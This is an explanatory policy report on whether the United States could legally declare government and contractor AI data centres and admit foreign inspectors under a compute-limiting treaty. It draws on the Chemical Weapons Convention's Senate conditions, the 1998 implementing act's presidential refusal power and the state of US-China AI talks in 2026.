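# Domestic legal and secrecy obstacles to declaring government AI facilities under a treaty

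## What would governments have to declare, and what does the chemical weapons treaty show?

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the data centres that house them draw so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Governments that want to limit or monitor AI by treaty could therefore count chips, much as they count missiles or stocks of nerve agent under arms control treaties. Each state would report what it holds and where, and foreign inspectors would check the report. Companies own most of the chips, but armies, intelligence services and government laboratories use them too. A government's domestic law determines whether it may report its own AI sites and open them to foreigners. The United States and China matter most, because most frontier AI development takes place there.

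A treaty could oblige every member to list each data centre above a certain number of chips, including those run by the military and the intelligence services. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task), published a draft along these lines in November 2025. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also prohibit any concentration of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2022) outside monitored facilities.

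The limit of 16 H100s would cover facilities far smaller than the giant training centres. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two standard servers. At 40 percent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would need a little under three weeks to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. A defence ministry with three such servers in one room would exceed the limit, because the rule, as Scher and colleagues summarise it, applies to the number of chips, regardless of who owns them.

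Scher and colleagues list mandatory reporting as one of several ways the coalition would find chips, along with supply-chain tracking, state intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to any site, declared or not, at the request of a state that suspects a violation). A declaration is useful alongside these methods only if its entries contain information that others can check. Each entry would need at least the site's location, its operator, the number and type of chips, the power supply and the purpose. Satellite images can confirm that a building exists, sales records can support or undermine a chip count, and a power line carrying twice the stated load would give other states reason to ask for an explanation. A site's purpose is much harder to confirm from outside.

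Such an entry would reveal far more about some sites than about others. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons for the US Department of Energy. Its location, its operator, its more than 40,000 accelerator chips, its power draw of roughly 30 megawatts and the broad outline of its purpose are all public. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, acknowledges a data centre at Bluffdale, Utah, but publishes no inventory of the chips inside. If some agency has a site whose existence is secret, declaring the address alone would reveal that the site exists.

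### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It is the most useful precedent here because it covers both military sites and private factories, and because the United States had to pass new domestic law to carry it out. The treaty entered into force in April 1997 with the United States and China among its original members, and 193 states now belong.

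A new member has 30 days to file its first declaration. It must report any chemical weapons that it owns or possesses, and any in a place under its jurisdiction or control, with precise locations and a detailed inventory. It must also report every facility that has produced such weapons since 1946. Other declarations cover ordinary industry, since some ingredients of chemical weapons also go into inks, plastics and pesticides. The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by danger, and sets reporting thresholds. The threshold for a single plant is one tonne a year for most Schedule 2 chemicals and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals, which include phosgene. A chip threshold would serve the same purpose for AI, which also has mostly civilian uses.

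States send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which employs the inspectors. In a routine inspection, inspectors check whether a declared site matches its declaration, with 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours for a Schedule 3 plant. Routine inspections cannot find undeclared sites, so the Convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection at any location under another member's jurisdiction or control. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block the request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state must let the team inside the perimeter within 108 hours of the team's arrival at the point of entry, although the two sides may negotiate what the inspectors see there ("managed access"). No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so although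 states have long experience with routine inspections, they have almost none with the kind that would matter most for a hidden data centre.

Each member must also name a national authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and other members. In the United States, the State Department fills that role, while the Commerce Department collects reports from chemical companies. The choice of office would matter for an AI treaty, because that office would have to get chip counts from agencies that do not normally share them even with each other.

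The Convention makes allowances for domestic law. Members must adopt national legislation in accordance with their constitutional processes. In a challenge inspection, a state must provide the greatest degree of access "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property rights and searches. Congress went further in the American statute, which among other things lets the president refuse an inspection request.

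The chemical weapons treaty is a better model for declaring AI facilities than for inspecting them. A routine inspection of a Schedule 2 plant lasts at most 96 hours, and a chemical sample can show what the plant has been making. But a chip looks the same whether it is training a new model or answering questions with an old one. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors ongoing physical access at first, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could reduce the need for visits.

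The CWC offers one precedent for a long stay. OPCW inspectors stayed continuously at the American plants that destroyed the country's chemical stockpile, until the work ended in July 2023. Private contractors ran some of those plants for the government. The United States has therefore tolerated foreign inspectors at sensitive government sites for years. But it had already decided to destroy what those plants held, while an intelligence service that uses a data centre every day has much more to protect.

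### Declaring a site and admitting inspectors

In domestic law, verification is at least two obligations, and different rules obstruct each.

A duty to declare requires a government to hand over information, so it can raise legal problems even if no inspections take place. A government already has most of the facts about its own sites or can order its agencies to supply them. Its main obstacle for these sites is secrecy law, which may forbid officials to give those facts to a foreign state or an international body. For a company's site, the government must first obtain the facts, which usually requires a statute that compels the company to report.

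The duty to admit inspectors means letting foreign nationals enter a building, look at equipment and perhaps question staff. The relevant law includes constitutional limits on searches, rules on who may enter a secure area, and any power to refuse a request. Secrecy law applies here too, because inspectors learn things on site that no declaration contained.

A state can declare a site but fail in its duty to admit inspectors. If it declares a military data centre and then refuses entry, other members have an address and a number they cannot confirm, although their intelligence services can watch the building. If it omits the site, routine inspectors have nothing to visit, and an inspection depends on another state being suspicious enough, and willing enough, to request a challenge inspection. Amending secrecy law would help with omitted sites but not with refused entry.

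### Three kinds of government AI facility

Government AI facilities also differ in who stands between the inspector and the chips.

At a state-run facility, the agency owns the building and its employees operate the machines. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies against unreasonable searches, but it does not protect a federal agency from its own government. If the president wants to admit inspectors, there is no private owner who can object. Secrecy is almost the only obstacle, but it can be a severe one because even the location of some of these sites may be sensitive.

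Contractor-run facilities are common in the American nuclear complex. At Livermore, the government owns the land, buildings and computers, and a private company manages the laboratory under contract. The government can use that contract to require the company to cooperate with inspectors. But the company has its own employees, trade secrets and perhaps offices nearby, and it keeps its legal rights even when it works for the government.

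Leased commercial capacity is the most awkward case. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded cloud contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a joint ceiling of $9 billion. Under such contracts, the company owns the chips and may serve other customers from the same building. It can state the location and the chip count, but it may not know what the agency computes there. The agency knows its own work but may not know how many chips supply the computing time it buys, so neither could complete the entry alone. The company might readily declare the building as an ordinary commercial site, but the customer's name is secret. And because the premises are private, the Fourth Amendment protects the company in a way that it does not protect a federal agency.

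Leasing can cross borders too. If a treaty copied the CWC's reference to places under a state's jurisdiction or control, the duty to declare would fall on the country where the chips are located, even if a foreign defence ministry were renting them from another continent. The US government is already concerned about rented capacity. In November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

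### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Neither the US nor China has announced anything close to a duty to declare AI compute. In Manhattan in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The proposal left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion in that month's trade talks the first dialogue of its kind, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

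President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The differences are that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for it, and promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing promised it "in" November. Neither quoted passage mentions chips, data centres or inspections. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to notify the other about.

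An incident channel requires a state to disclose much less than a declaration does. A government can warn another that a model has escaped its operators' control without revealing where its other chips are or how many it has. The agenda for the November talks was similarly limited. Bessent said the dialogue would cover assessing advanced models before deployment and maintaining human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). On the Chinese side, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account of the state broadcaster, expected talks on grading risks, rules for reporting incidents and a wider role for other countries, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The reporting rules would be closest to a declaration, because they would set what information each state must provide, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

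It is unclear whether that exchange took place or what it produced. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month. The result that became public came from Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. More than a week later neither government had explained how this would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Such a promise would also not require either government to list its military computers. At the same gathering Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They were due to meet again in mid-December,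 at the G20 summit in Miami.

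## What did the Senate and Congress demand before the US carried out the chemical weapons treaty?

If the talks with China ever led to a treaty, the president could sign it but could not ratify it without the Senate's consent. Article II of the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to agree. With all 100 present, that means 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a treaty.

The Senate consents to a treaty by passing a resolution, which can include conditions. The president may decline to ratify the treaty, but if he ratifies it, he accepts those conditions. Most conditions need no agreement from the treaty's other members because they govern what American officials do at home, such as certifying a fact to Congress or withholding a payment. A reservation, by contrast, changes what a country owes the other members. They can object to it, and a treaty can forbid reservations.

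### How the treaty got through the Senate

The United States signed the CWC in January 1993, and President Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1996), chaired by the treaty's leading opponent, Jesse Helms, did not send it to the full Senate until September 1996, with 7 conditions and 11 declarations. By April 1997 there were 33 conditions. Five would have prevented Clinton from ratifying, according to the *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours arms control. One of the five would have made the United States wait for Russia to join. The Senate dropped those five and approved the treaty with the other 28 on 24 April, by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Clinton ratified the treaty the next day, four days before it took effect.

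On the eve of the vote, Thomas Moore of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made the opponents' case in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). He pointed out that earlier arms treaties had bound governments, while this one would send inspectors into private American plants and their files. He warned that companies could lose trade secrets without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires when the government takes property. He also thought the treaty would work unevenly, because American officials tend to obey treaties strictly, sometimes more strictly than the text demands, while a government that joined in bad faith could use its membership as cover, as Iraq had done under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

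Moore's point about uneven compliance applies to AI too. A US agency that left chips out of its declaration would face a much greater risk of leaks, lawsuits and congressional hearings than a Chinese ministry would. Many senators who voted for the CWC had similar doubts. In condition 10, the U.S. Senate (1997) recorded concern that the intelligence agencies had little confidence in their ability to monitor compliance, and it asked for briefings at least four times a year.

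Senators also objected to Article XXII, which forbids reservations to the treaty's main text, because they saw it as an attempt to limit their constitutional role. Condition 1 required Clinton to certify that he had told every other member that the Senate kept its right to attach reservations anyway. The Senate then attached none, so no other government had to respond. Condition 17 advised American negotiators never to accept such a ban again and advised the Senate to reject any future treaty that contained one. This was only the "sense of the Senate", which does not bind later senators, but a ban on reservations in an AI treaty would still give some of them a reason to vote no, regardless of the treaty's other terms. Without a ban, though, any member could exempt its military data centres by reservation.

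In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to carry out all 28 of the Senate's conditions, but added that a condition cannot change which branch of government holds which powers. Congress can enforce a condition about money by withholding funds, but it would have a harder time enforcing one about how the president conducts diplomacy.

### The conditions that affect declarations and inspections

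Condition 28 requires warrants when an owner refuses entry, and condition 5 restricts the intelligence that the United States may give the OPCW. Several other conditions would matter just as much if the Senate copied them into an AI treaty.

Under condition 12, nothing in the CWC requires or authorises any action that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". This changed little in US law, since a treaty cannot override the Constitution anyway. Its main effect is to let other members know that the US will decide for itself whether an inspection or a demand for records is unconstitutional. If an American court ruled in favour of a data centre owner who objected on those grounds, the US government would treat the matter as closed, even if the treaty body disagreed.

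Condition 16 protects business secrets by threatening the OPCW's budget. If the president finds persuasive evidence that an OPCW employee deliberately leaked an American company's confidential information and caused a loss, he must tell Congress within 30 days. The OPCW's director-general then has 270 days to waive the employee's legal immunity. If the director-general does not, the United States withholds half of its annual dues until the immunity is waived or the injured company is satisfied. Condition 22 capped those dues at $25 million a year, adjustable for inflation, so the penalty started at no more than $12.5 million a year. That would be small compared with what a frontier AI company would lose if a chip design or trained model leaked.

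In the treaty's early days, a US intelligence official told the Arms Control Association that there were no known attempts to steal secrets through the inspections. This is weak evidence, because inspectors had by then visited only government sites in the United States. But private companies worked at those sites, so the evidence is at least relevant to AI facilities that contractors run for the government.

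Condition 18 made the president certify that no sample from the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. Clinton did so in a message to Congress dated the day after the vote, the White House's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1997), and Congress later wrote the ban into law. Yet the CWC's annex on verification lets inspectors send samples to certified laboratories away from the site. The ban therefore has much the same effect as a reservation, but the Senate imposed it without asking the other members. An inspector at an AI facility might want to take away a chip that shows signs of tampering, or a copy of the logs of what a cluster has been computing. Under a similar rule, Chinese inspectors would have to examine both in the United States, and China could insist on the same rule for American inspectors.

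Condition 7 required Clinton to certify that nothing in the CWC obliged the United States to weaken its export controls on chemicals and the technology for making them. Senators would probably want the same assurance about export controls on AI chips before they approved any AI treaty with China.

The Senate also wanted a say in later changes. Condition 6 requires another two-thirds vote on every formal amendment. Technical changes to the CWC's annexes follow a quicker procedure that needs no ratification. For new entries on the chemical lists, condition 23 requires only that the president notify, report to and consult the Senate. Any computing threshold in an AI treaty will also need revision, because better training methods keep reducing the computing power that a given model needs. Under the same conditions, the president could accept a lower threshold after consulting senators if it were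 in an annex, but would need 67 votes again if it were in the main text.

### What Congress added in 1998

The government needed a statute to make chemical companies file reports or admit inspectors, because ratification alone did not give it that power. Congress passed one, *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation* (U.S. Congress, 1998), which addressed many of the opponents' complaints.

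The act lets a company sue the US government if an inspector leaks its trade secrets. The government may not plead sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. The company must give a year's notice, during which the State Department looks for a diplomatic remedy. In court, the company must produce enough evidence that an inspector took or divulged the information without authorisation, and the government must then disprove it. American taxpayers pay for a foreign inspector's leak, though the act is meant to recover the money. The leaker, and any foreign company that knowingly helped, face at least ten years of sanctions. A foreign government that knowingly helped faces at least five, unless the president waives them. The right to sue met Moore's objection about compensation. Congress might hesitate to make the same promise to AI companies, because the act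 does not cap damages and a frontier developer's secrets could be worth billions.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but the 1998 act exempts confidential business information that companies supply under the treaty. The government can still share this information with the OPCW, other member states and committees of Congress. It can also publish it if it decides that doing so is in the national interest, normally after giving the company 30 days' notice. An official who leaks it faces up to five years in prison. Such a rule would suit a cloud company that is willing to give an inspectorate its chip count but doesn't want competitors to see it. The rule covers only business secrets, so it would not protect a classified fact, such as the name of an intelligence agency that rents the chips.

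The act also requires an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team. It bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace safety agency from joining, so a plant owner need not fear that a chemical weapons inspection will lead to a pollution fine.

The CWC lets a state object to individual inspectors. The act tells the president to give great weight to any reasonable belief that an inspector has links to terrorism, has done something that would be a felony under American law, or poses a risk to US "national security or economic well-being". No court may review the objection. The economic ground is so broad that, under an AI treaty, a president could use it to reject every Chinese chip engineer, and Beijing could do the same to Americans. Inspectors from other countries would then have to do the work, and both sides would have to trust them.

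A less conspicuous provision of the act narrows the declaration by exempting companies from reporting any mixture that contains less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. The OPCW's members settled on 30 percent in May 2000, as Zanders, Hersh and colleagues (2001) recorded in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*. An American plant making large amounts of a 50 percent mixture therefore belonged in the declaration under the international guideline, but the government could not make it report. The same could happen with AI if a treaty adopted the limit of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues propose and Congress required reports only above 1,000. American companies with more than 16 H100s but no more than 1,000 would then have no legal duty to report them.

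Supporters of the CWC thought Congress had gone too far. Levy (1999), in *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control*, singled out the ban on foreign analysis of samples and the president's power to refuse an inspection. She argued that both weakened verification tools the United States had insisted on during the negotiations, and that other states could follow the example. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reported the same worry among the treaty's advocates. The argument is strong because American intelligence agencies already doubted that they could catch cheats, and the exemptions gave potential cheats a respectable excuse.

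But the protections may also have helped keep companies' support. Levy gave the chemical industry much of the credit for the Senate vote. The industry had advised negotiators since the 1970s and hosted trial inspections. By contrast, in the early 1990s the US government let Russian delegations into two American commercial sites over the drug industry's objections. No secrets appear to have leaked, but drug companies concluded they could not rely on the government to protect them and became wary of inspections under the biological weapons treaty. An administration that wants AI companies to support a treaty would benefit from involving them before it signs.

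### Three years late

The US government filed a version of its own initial declaration in May 1997, within weeks of the treaty taking effect. Its declaration for private industry took about three years.

| Date | Step | Months after the treaty took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 1997 | The CWC takes effect | 0 |
| 29 May 1997 | Industry declarations fall due | 1 |
| 23 June 1998 | Clinton vetoes a bill that contains the implementing act | 14 |
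| 21 October 1998 | The implementing act becomes law | 18 |
| 25 June 1999 | An executive order divides the work among agencies | 26 |
| 30 December 1999 | The Commerce Department issues its final rules | 32 |
| April 2000 | The United States submits its first industry declarations | 36 |
| May 2000 | Inspectors make their first visit to an American industrial site | Just over 36 |

The deadline in the table follows the treaty's 30-day rule, which makes the declarations about 35 months late. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* puts the deadline in July 1997, which would make them about 33 months late.

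Congress accounts for half of the three years, partly because it had attached the implementing act to a bill that would punish foreign companies for helping Iran's missile programme. The bill passed the House by 392 to 22 and the Senate by 90 to 4, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Vetoes Sanctions Bill; Sets, Imposes New Sanctions on Russia*. Clinton vetoed it. In his *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Legislation* (1998), he objected that the bill would impose sanctions on too little evidence and asked for the chemical weapons part as a separate bill. He also admitted that the United States had not yet fully carried out its obligations. The veto left the government unable to declare activities at commercial sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Vetoes Bill With CWC Provision* (1998). Four months later Congress added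 the act to a large spending bill, which Clinton signed.

The executive branch accounts for the other half of the delay. It took eight months to produce the executive order and another six to finish the rules. Levy blamed a bureaucratic logjam and said that industry had not resisted.

The OPCW had planned to inspect American plants in 1999 but had to send some of those inspectors to other countries, which annoyed governments whose companies got the extra visits. Europe received close to 60 percent of industry inspections in 1998, according to Levy. In the second half of 1999 the OPCW expected to make only a token number of industry visits, though its inspectors could have handled two or three a week. By May 2000 OPCW inspectors had carried out more than 300 industrial inspections in other countries, some at foreign subsidiaries of American companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and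 Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000). By then the bureau, part of the Commerce Department, had processed declarations for 84 of the more sensitive American sites and expected about 475 more.

The United States also lost some standing to criticise others, since it was breaking the treaty itself. But the damage was limited. Many members were late, and at an early count only 78 of 108 had filed anything. By September 2002, according to Goldman, a Commerce Department official, his office was handling more than 700 declarations a year and had hosted 35 inspections.

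A similar delay would do more harm in an AI agreement. A company can build a large data centre in well under three years, so the first American declaration of commercial sites could arrive after rivals had planned and built new generations of data centres. China would also have little reason to open its own sites while it waited for the American declaration.

### Could an AI agreement avoid the two-thirds vote?

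A president can also make a congressional-executive agreement, which both houses approve by ordinary legislation, as they usually do for trade agreements. Another option is a political commitment, a promise between governments that has no legal force and needs no vote.

Congress has limited the president's choice of how to make arms control agreements. Under section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, no action under any statute may oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with "further affirmative legislation" from Congress. The section therefore allows a congressional-executive agreement, which President Richard Nixon used in 1972 for the interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. Until 1994, the section covered any limit on arms, whether or not it was militarily significant.

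In condition 25, the Senate took a stricter position than the statute, declaring that it would consider militarily significant arms limits only as treaties. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the Senate had attached this condition to major arms control treaties in recent years to discourage presidents from seeking approval by simple majorities in both houses instead. The condition is a statement of intent that a later Senate could ignore. But a president seeking simple majorities would still need votes from some of the senators whose power he was bypassing.

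Whether either rule applies to AI depends on what the agreement does. A duty to declare AI compute would not limit anything, so section 2573 would probably not block it. A cap on the Defense Department's training runs is harder to classify. Data centres are not weapons in the ordinary sense, but opponents would point out that a cap could still limit the weapons and planning systems that depend on them.

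A political commitment would be the fastest route, and Washington and Beijing already use such commitments. The understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military operations, which Udinmwen described, seems to be one. So does their September agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. A president could similarly promise to declare federal data centres and order agencies to supply the figures, as far as secrecy law allows. The CWC offers some support for this, because the government declared its own chemical weapons sites long before Congress passed the implementing act. But the next president could cancel the promise on the first day in office.

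Such a promise also could not compel a cloud company to report the chips it leases to the Pentagon. The company might agree to report them in its contract, but a general duty to report would need a statute. That need is the best argument for a congressional-executive agreement. A single bill could approve the deal, require companies to report, and protect the secrets they disclose, which would avoid a delay like the 18 months the CWC spent waiting for its implementing act. The bill would normally need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, seven fewer than a treaty needs, but it would also have to pass the House.

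Neither number appears close to being met. In September 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on the development, testing and use of frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Even if all 17 voted for the resulting agreement, a treaty would need 50 more votes.

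## Can a US president refuse an inspection that a treaty requires?

Under US law, the president can refuse an inspection that a treaty requires. Section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 (22 U.S.C. § 6727) allows the president to deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests.

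That standard is easy to meet because the president need only find that harm is possible, which would be true of an inspection of almost any military data centre. The one limit is that a refusal must be consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons. Using the power to hide nerve gas would plainly fail that test, but the section does not assign anyone to apply it. It also sets no time limit on a refusal and does not require the president to explain it to Congress or the OPCW.

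Courts probably could not review a president's refusal of an inspection under section 307. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review how a president uses discretion that a statute has given him. A lawyer could argue otherwise because section 307 does not mention the courts, whereas the same act expressly bars them from reviewing a president's objection to an individual inspector. But it is hard to think of anyone who would sue, since the site's owner would usually welcome the refusal and foreign governments would complain through diplomats.

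The president's power under section 307 to refuse inspections covers private sites as well as government ones. The act defines "United States" to include every place under American jurisdiction or control, so the power may also reach some bases overseas. It probably covers routine inspections too, because Congress expressly limited the act's criminal warrant rule to challenge inspections but put no such limit in section 307. The argument for a narrower reading is that "inspection request" in the Convention usually means a request for a challenge inspection.

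A company does not have the president's power to refuse an inspection. The U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections* requires the State Department to authorise every inspection, and anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks the law. Under a similar AI statute, a cloud company that wanted to keep inspectors out of a building it leases to the Pentagon could withhold its consent, forcing the government to get a warrant, or ask the president to refuse the inspection.

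### The steps of a challenge inspection

Two parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) determine whether the treaty itself allows a refusal. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, creates the right to request a challenge inspection. Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the procedure.

A suspicious state would normally begin by asking questions. Members should try to settle doubts among themselves, and any member can ask the OPCW's Executive Council to obtain an answer from another member, which has 10 days to reply. But a state can skip this stage and request an inspection immediately. It sends the request to the Council and the director-general at the same time, stating the suspected violation and the information behind its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive,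 which leaves less time to hide evidence.

The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it requires a three-quarters majority, or 31 of the Council's 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both have seats on the Council, any nine of the other 39 members can ensure the inspection goes ahead by not voting against it.

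| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry | The director-general tells the inspected state which site the team will visit |
| 12 hours after the team's arrival | The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The inspected state accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival (24 for most declared sites) | The team reaches the boundary |
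| 108 hours after arrival | The team gets access inside |
| 84 hours of inspection | The inspection ends, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after the team's return | The team submits a preliminary report |

The 108 hours include 36 for reaching the site and 72 for negotiating its boundary. The inspected state may propose a wider boundary, but it must enclose the whole area the accuser requested. During the negotiations, inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles, though not people or their private cars. This makes it harder to remove bulky equipment from a chemical plant, and might catch a lorry full of chips leaving a data centre. But the data centre's operator could still erase the computing logs, or send a trained model out over a fibre-optic cable, before the negotiations ended.

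In its final report, the inspection team must assess how much access and cooperation it received. The Council then considers whether the inspected state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the inspection's cost.

### Does the treaty allow a refusal?

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member "shall permit" a challenge inspection. Under Part X of the Verification Annex, the inspected state "shall provide access" within the requested boundary. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, published on the government's US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, states that the annexes have the same legal force as the articles, so American officials could hardly dismiss Part X as guidance.

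A president's lawyers would rely on a different passage of Part X, which gives the inspected state the right to take measures "necessary to protect national security". They might argue that if the two sides negotiate how much access inspectors get, then in an extreme case inspectors could get none.

This reading is weak. The right applies "under managed access", which assumes that the inspectors get in. A state that gives less than full access must also make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means, such as letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use these protections to hide a violation. The treaty's allowance for constitutional obligations might protect a private owner, but it does little to support a refusal under section 307, which is an ordinary statute that gives the president a choice.

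A refusal under section 307 could therefore be valid in the United States and still break the treaty. When a statute and a treaty conflict, American courts apply whichever came later, which in this case is the act. But under international law, a domestic statute does not excuse breaking a treaty, a rule set out in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States never ratified that convention, but it regards much of it as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined.

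The consequences of a breach would mostly be political. The OPCW's members could suspend some of the United States' rights under the Convention or recommend collective measures against it. They could also take a grave case to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. An American president would probably worry more that refusing an inspection would make it harder to get inspectors into a Russian or Iranian site later.

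A president could try to avoid a breach by using section 307 selectively, for example by closing one building, admitting inspectors to the rest of the site and offering other evidence about what the closed building contains. The treaty leaves room for this if the evidence is good enough, but it does not allow a president to refuse the inspectors entry to the country.

### An untested power

No president has had occasion to use section 307 against a challenge inspection, because no state has ever requested one. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that none had been requested since 1997, and Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* described the procedure as still unused in 2026. No president is publicly known to have used section 307 against a routine inspection either. However, the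 annual report on inspections that the act requires has a classified version, so Congress could know of a refusal that the public does not.

The Navalny case shows how reluctant states are to request a challenge inspection. In February 2026, five European countries accused Russia of using the toxin epibatidine to kill Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who died in a Russian prison in 2024. Germany (2026) told the Executive Council that the poisoning revealed a second undeclared Russian chemical weapons programme. Few accusations under the treaty could be more serious. Yet instead of requesting an inspection, the five governments asked the Council to obtain clarification from Russia, as the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records. Russia replied eight days later, within the deadline. France wrote again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of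 Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

Other accusers have made the same choice. Mauritania, Chad and Benin sought clarification from Sudan in 2025. Britain, with the support of 44 countries, asked Russia directly about an earlier poisoning of Navalny (Meier and Kelle, 2021). *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, wanted the United States and its partners to push for a formal investigation in Russia (FDD, 2026).

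One reason for their restraint is that an inspection might find nothing. The chemist Marc-Michael Blum told Meduza that an ordinary laboratory had probably made the epibatidine and could remove any traces before inspectors arrived. The accuser would then have used up political goodwill to get a report that Russia could present as clearing it. An AI treaty would have the same problem if the suspicion was about what a cluster had computed, because an operator can delete files much faster than it can clean a laboratory. A suspicion about undeclared chips would be easier to confirm.

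Some members are also not fully prepared to receive inspectors. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not told the OPCW which airports or other points of entry its inspection teams should use, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. The United States, by contrast, has rules for challenge inspections at home, including rules on samples and the reporting of costs, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clarification of Possible Non-Compliance with the Convention; Challenge Inspection Procedures*.

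### Did the exception weaken the treaty?

Levy's fear that other states would copy the exception is hard to confirm. Critics name India most often, and the dates fit, because India passed its own Chemical Weapons Convention Act in 2000, two years after the American one. But the background text to that act, which the legal database Indian Kanoon reproduces, describes challenge inspections at short notice on "any facility or location". This shows that India's government understood the duty, but not whether another clause of the act lets it refuse.

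It is also hard to attribute the lack of challenge inspections to section 307. The clause does not protect Russia, Syria or Sudan, and their accusers had other reasons not to request inspections. The clearest evidence of its effect would be a government that wanted to inspect an American site but did not ask because it expected the president to refuse, but governments rarely publicise such decisions.

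The exception's defenders can plausibly reply that it has not harmed the treaty in practice. The argument that it helped get the United States to join is weaker, because section 307 became law about 18 months after the Senate approved the treaty and so cannot have won that vote. At most, it helped the implementing act pass Congress. Even that is hard to show, because the act was part of a larger bill both times it came to a vote. It is impossible to tell from either vote how many members would have opposed the act without section 307.

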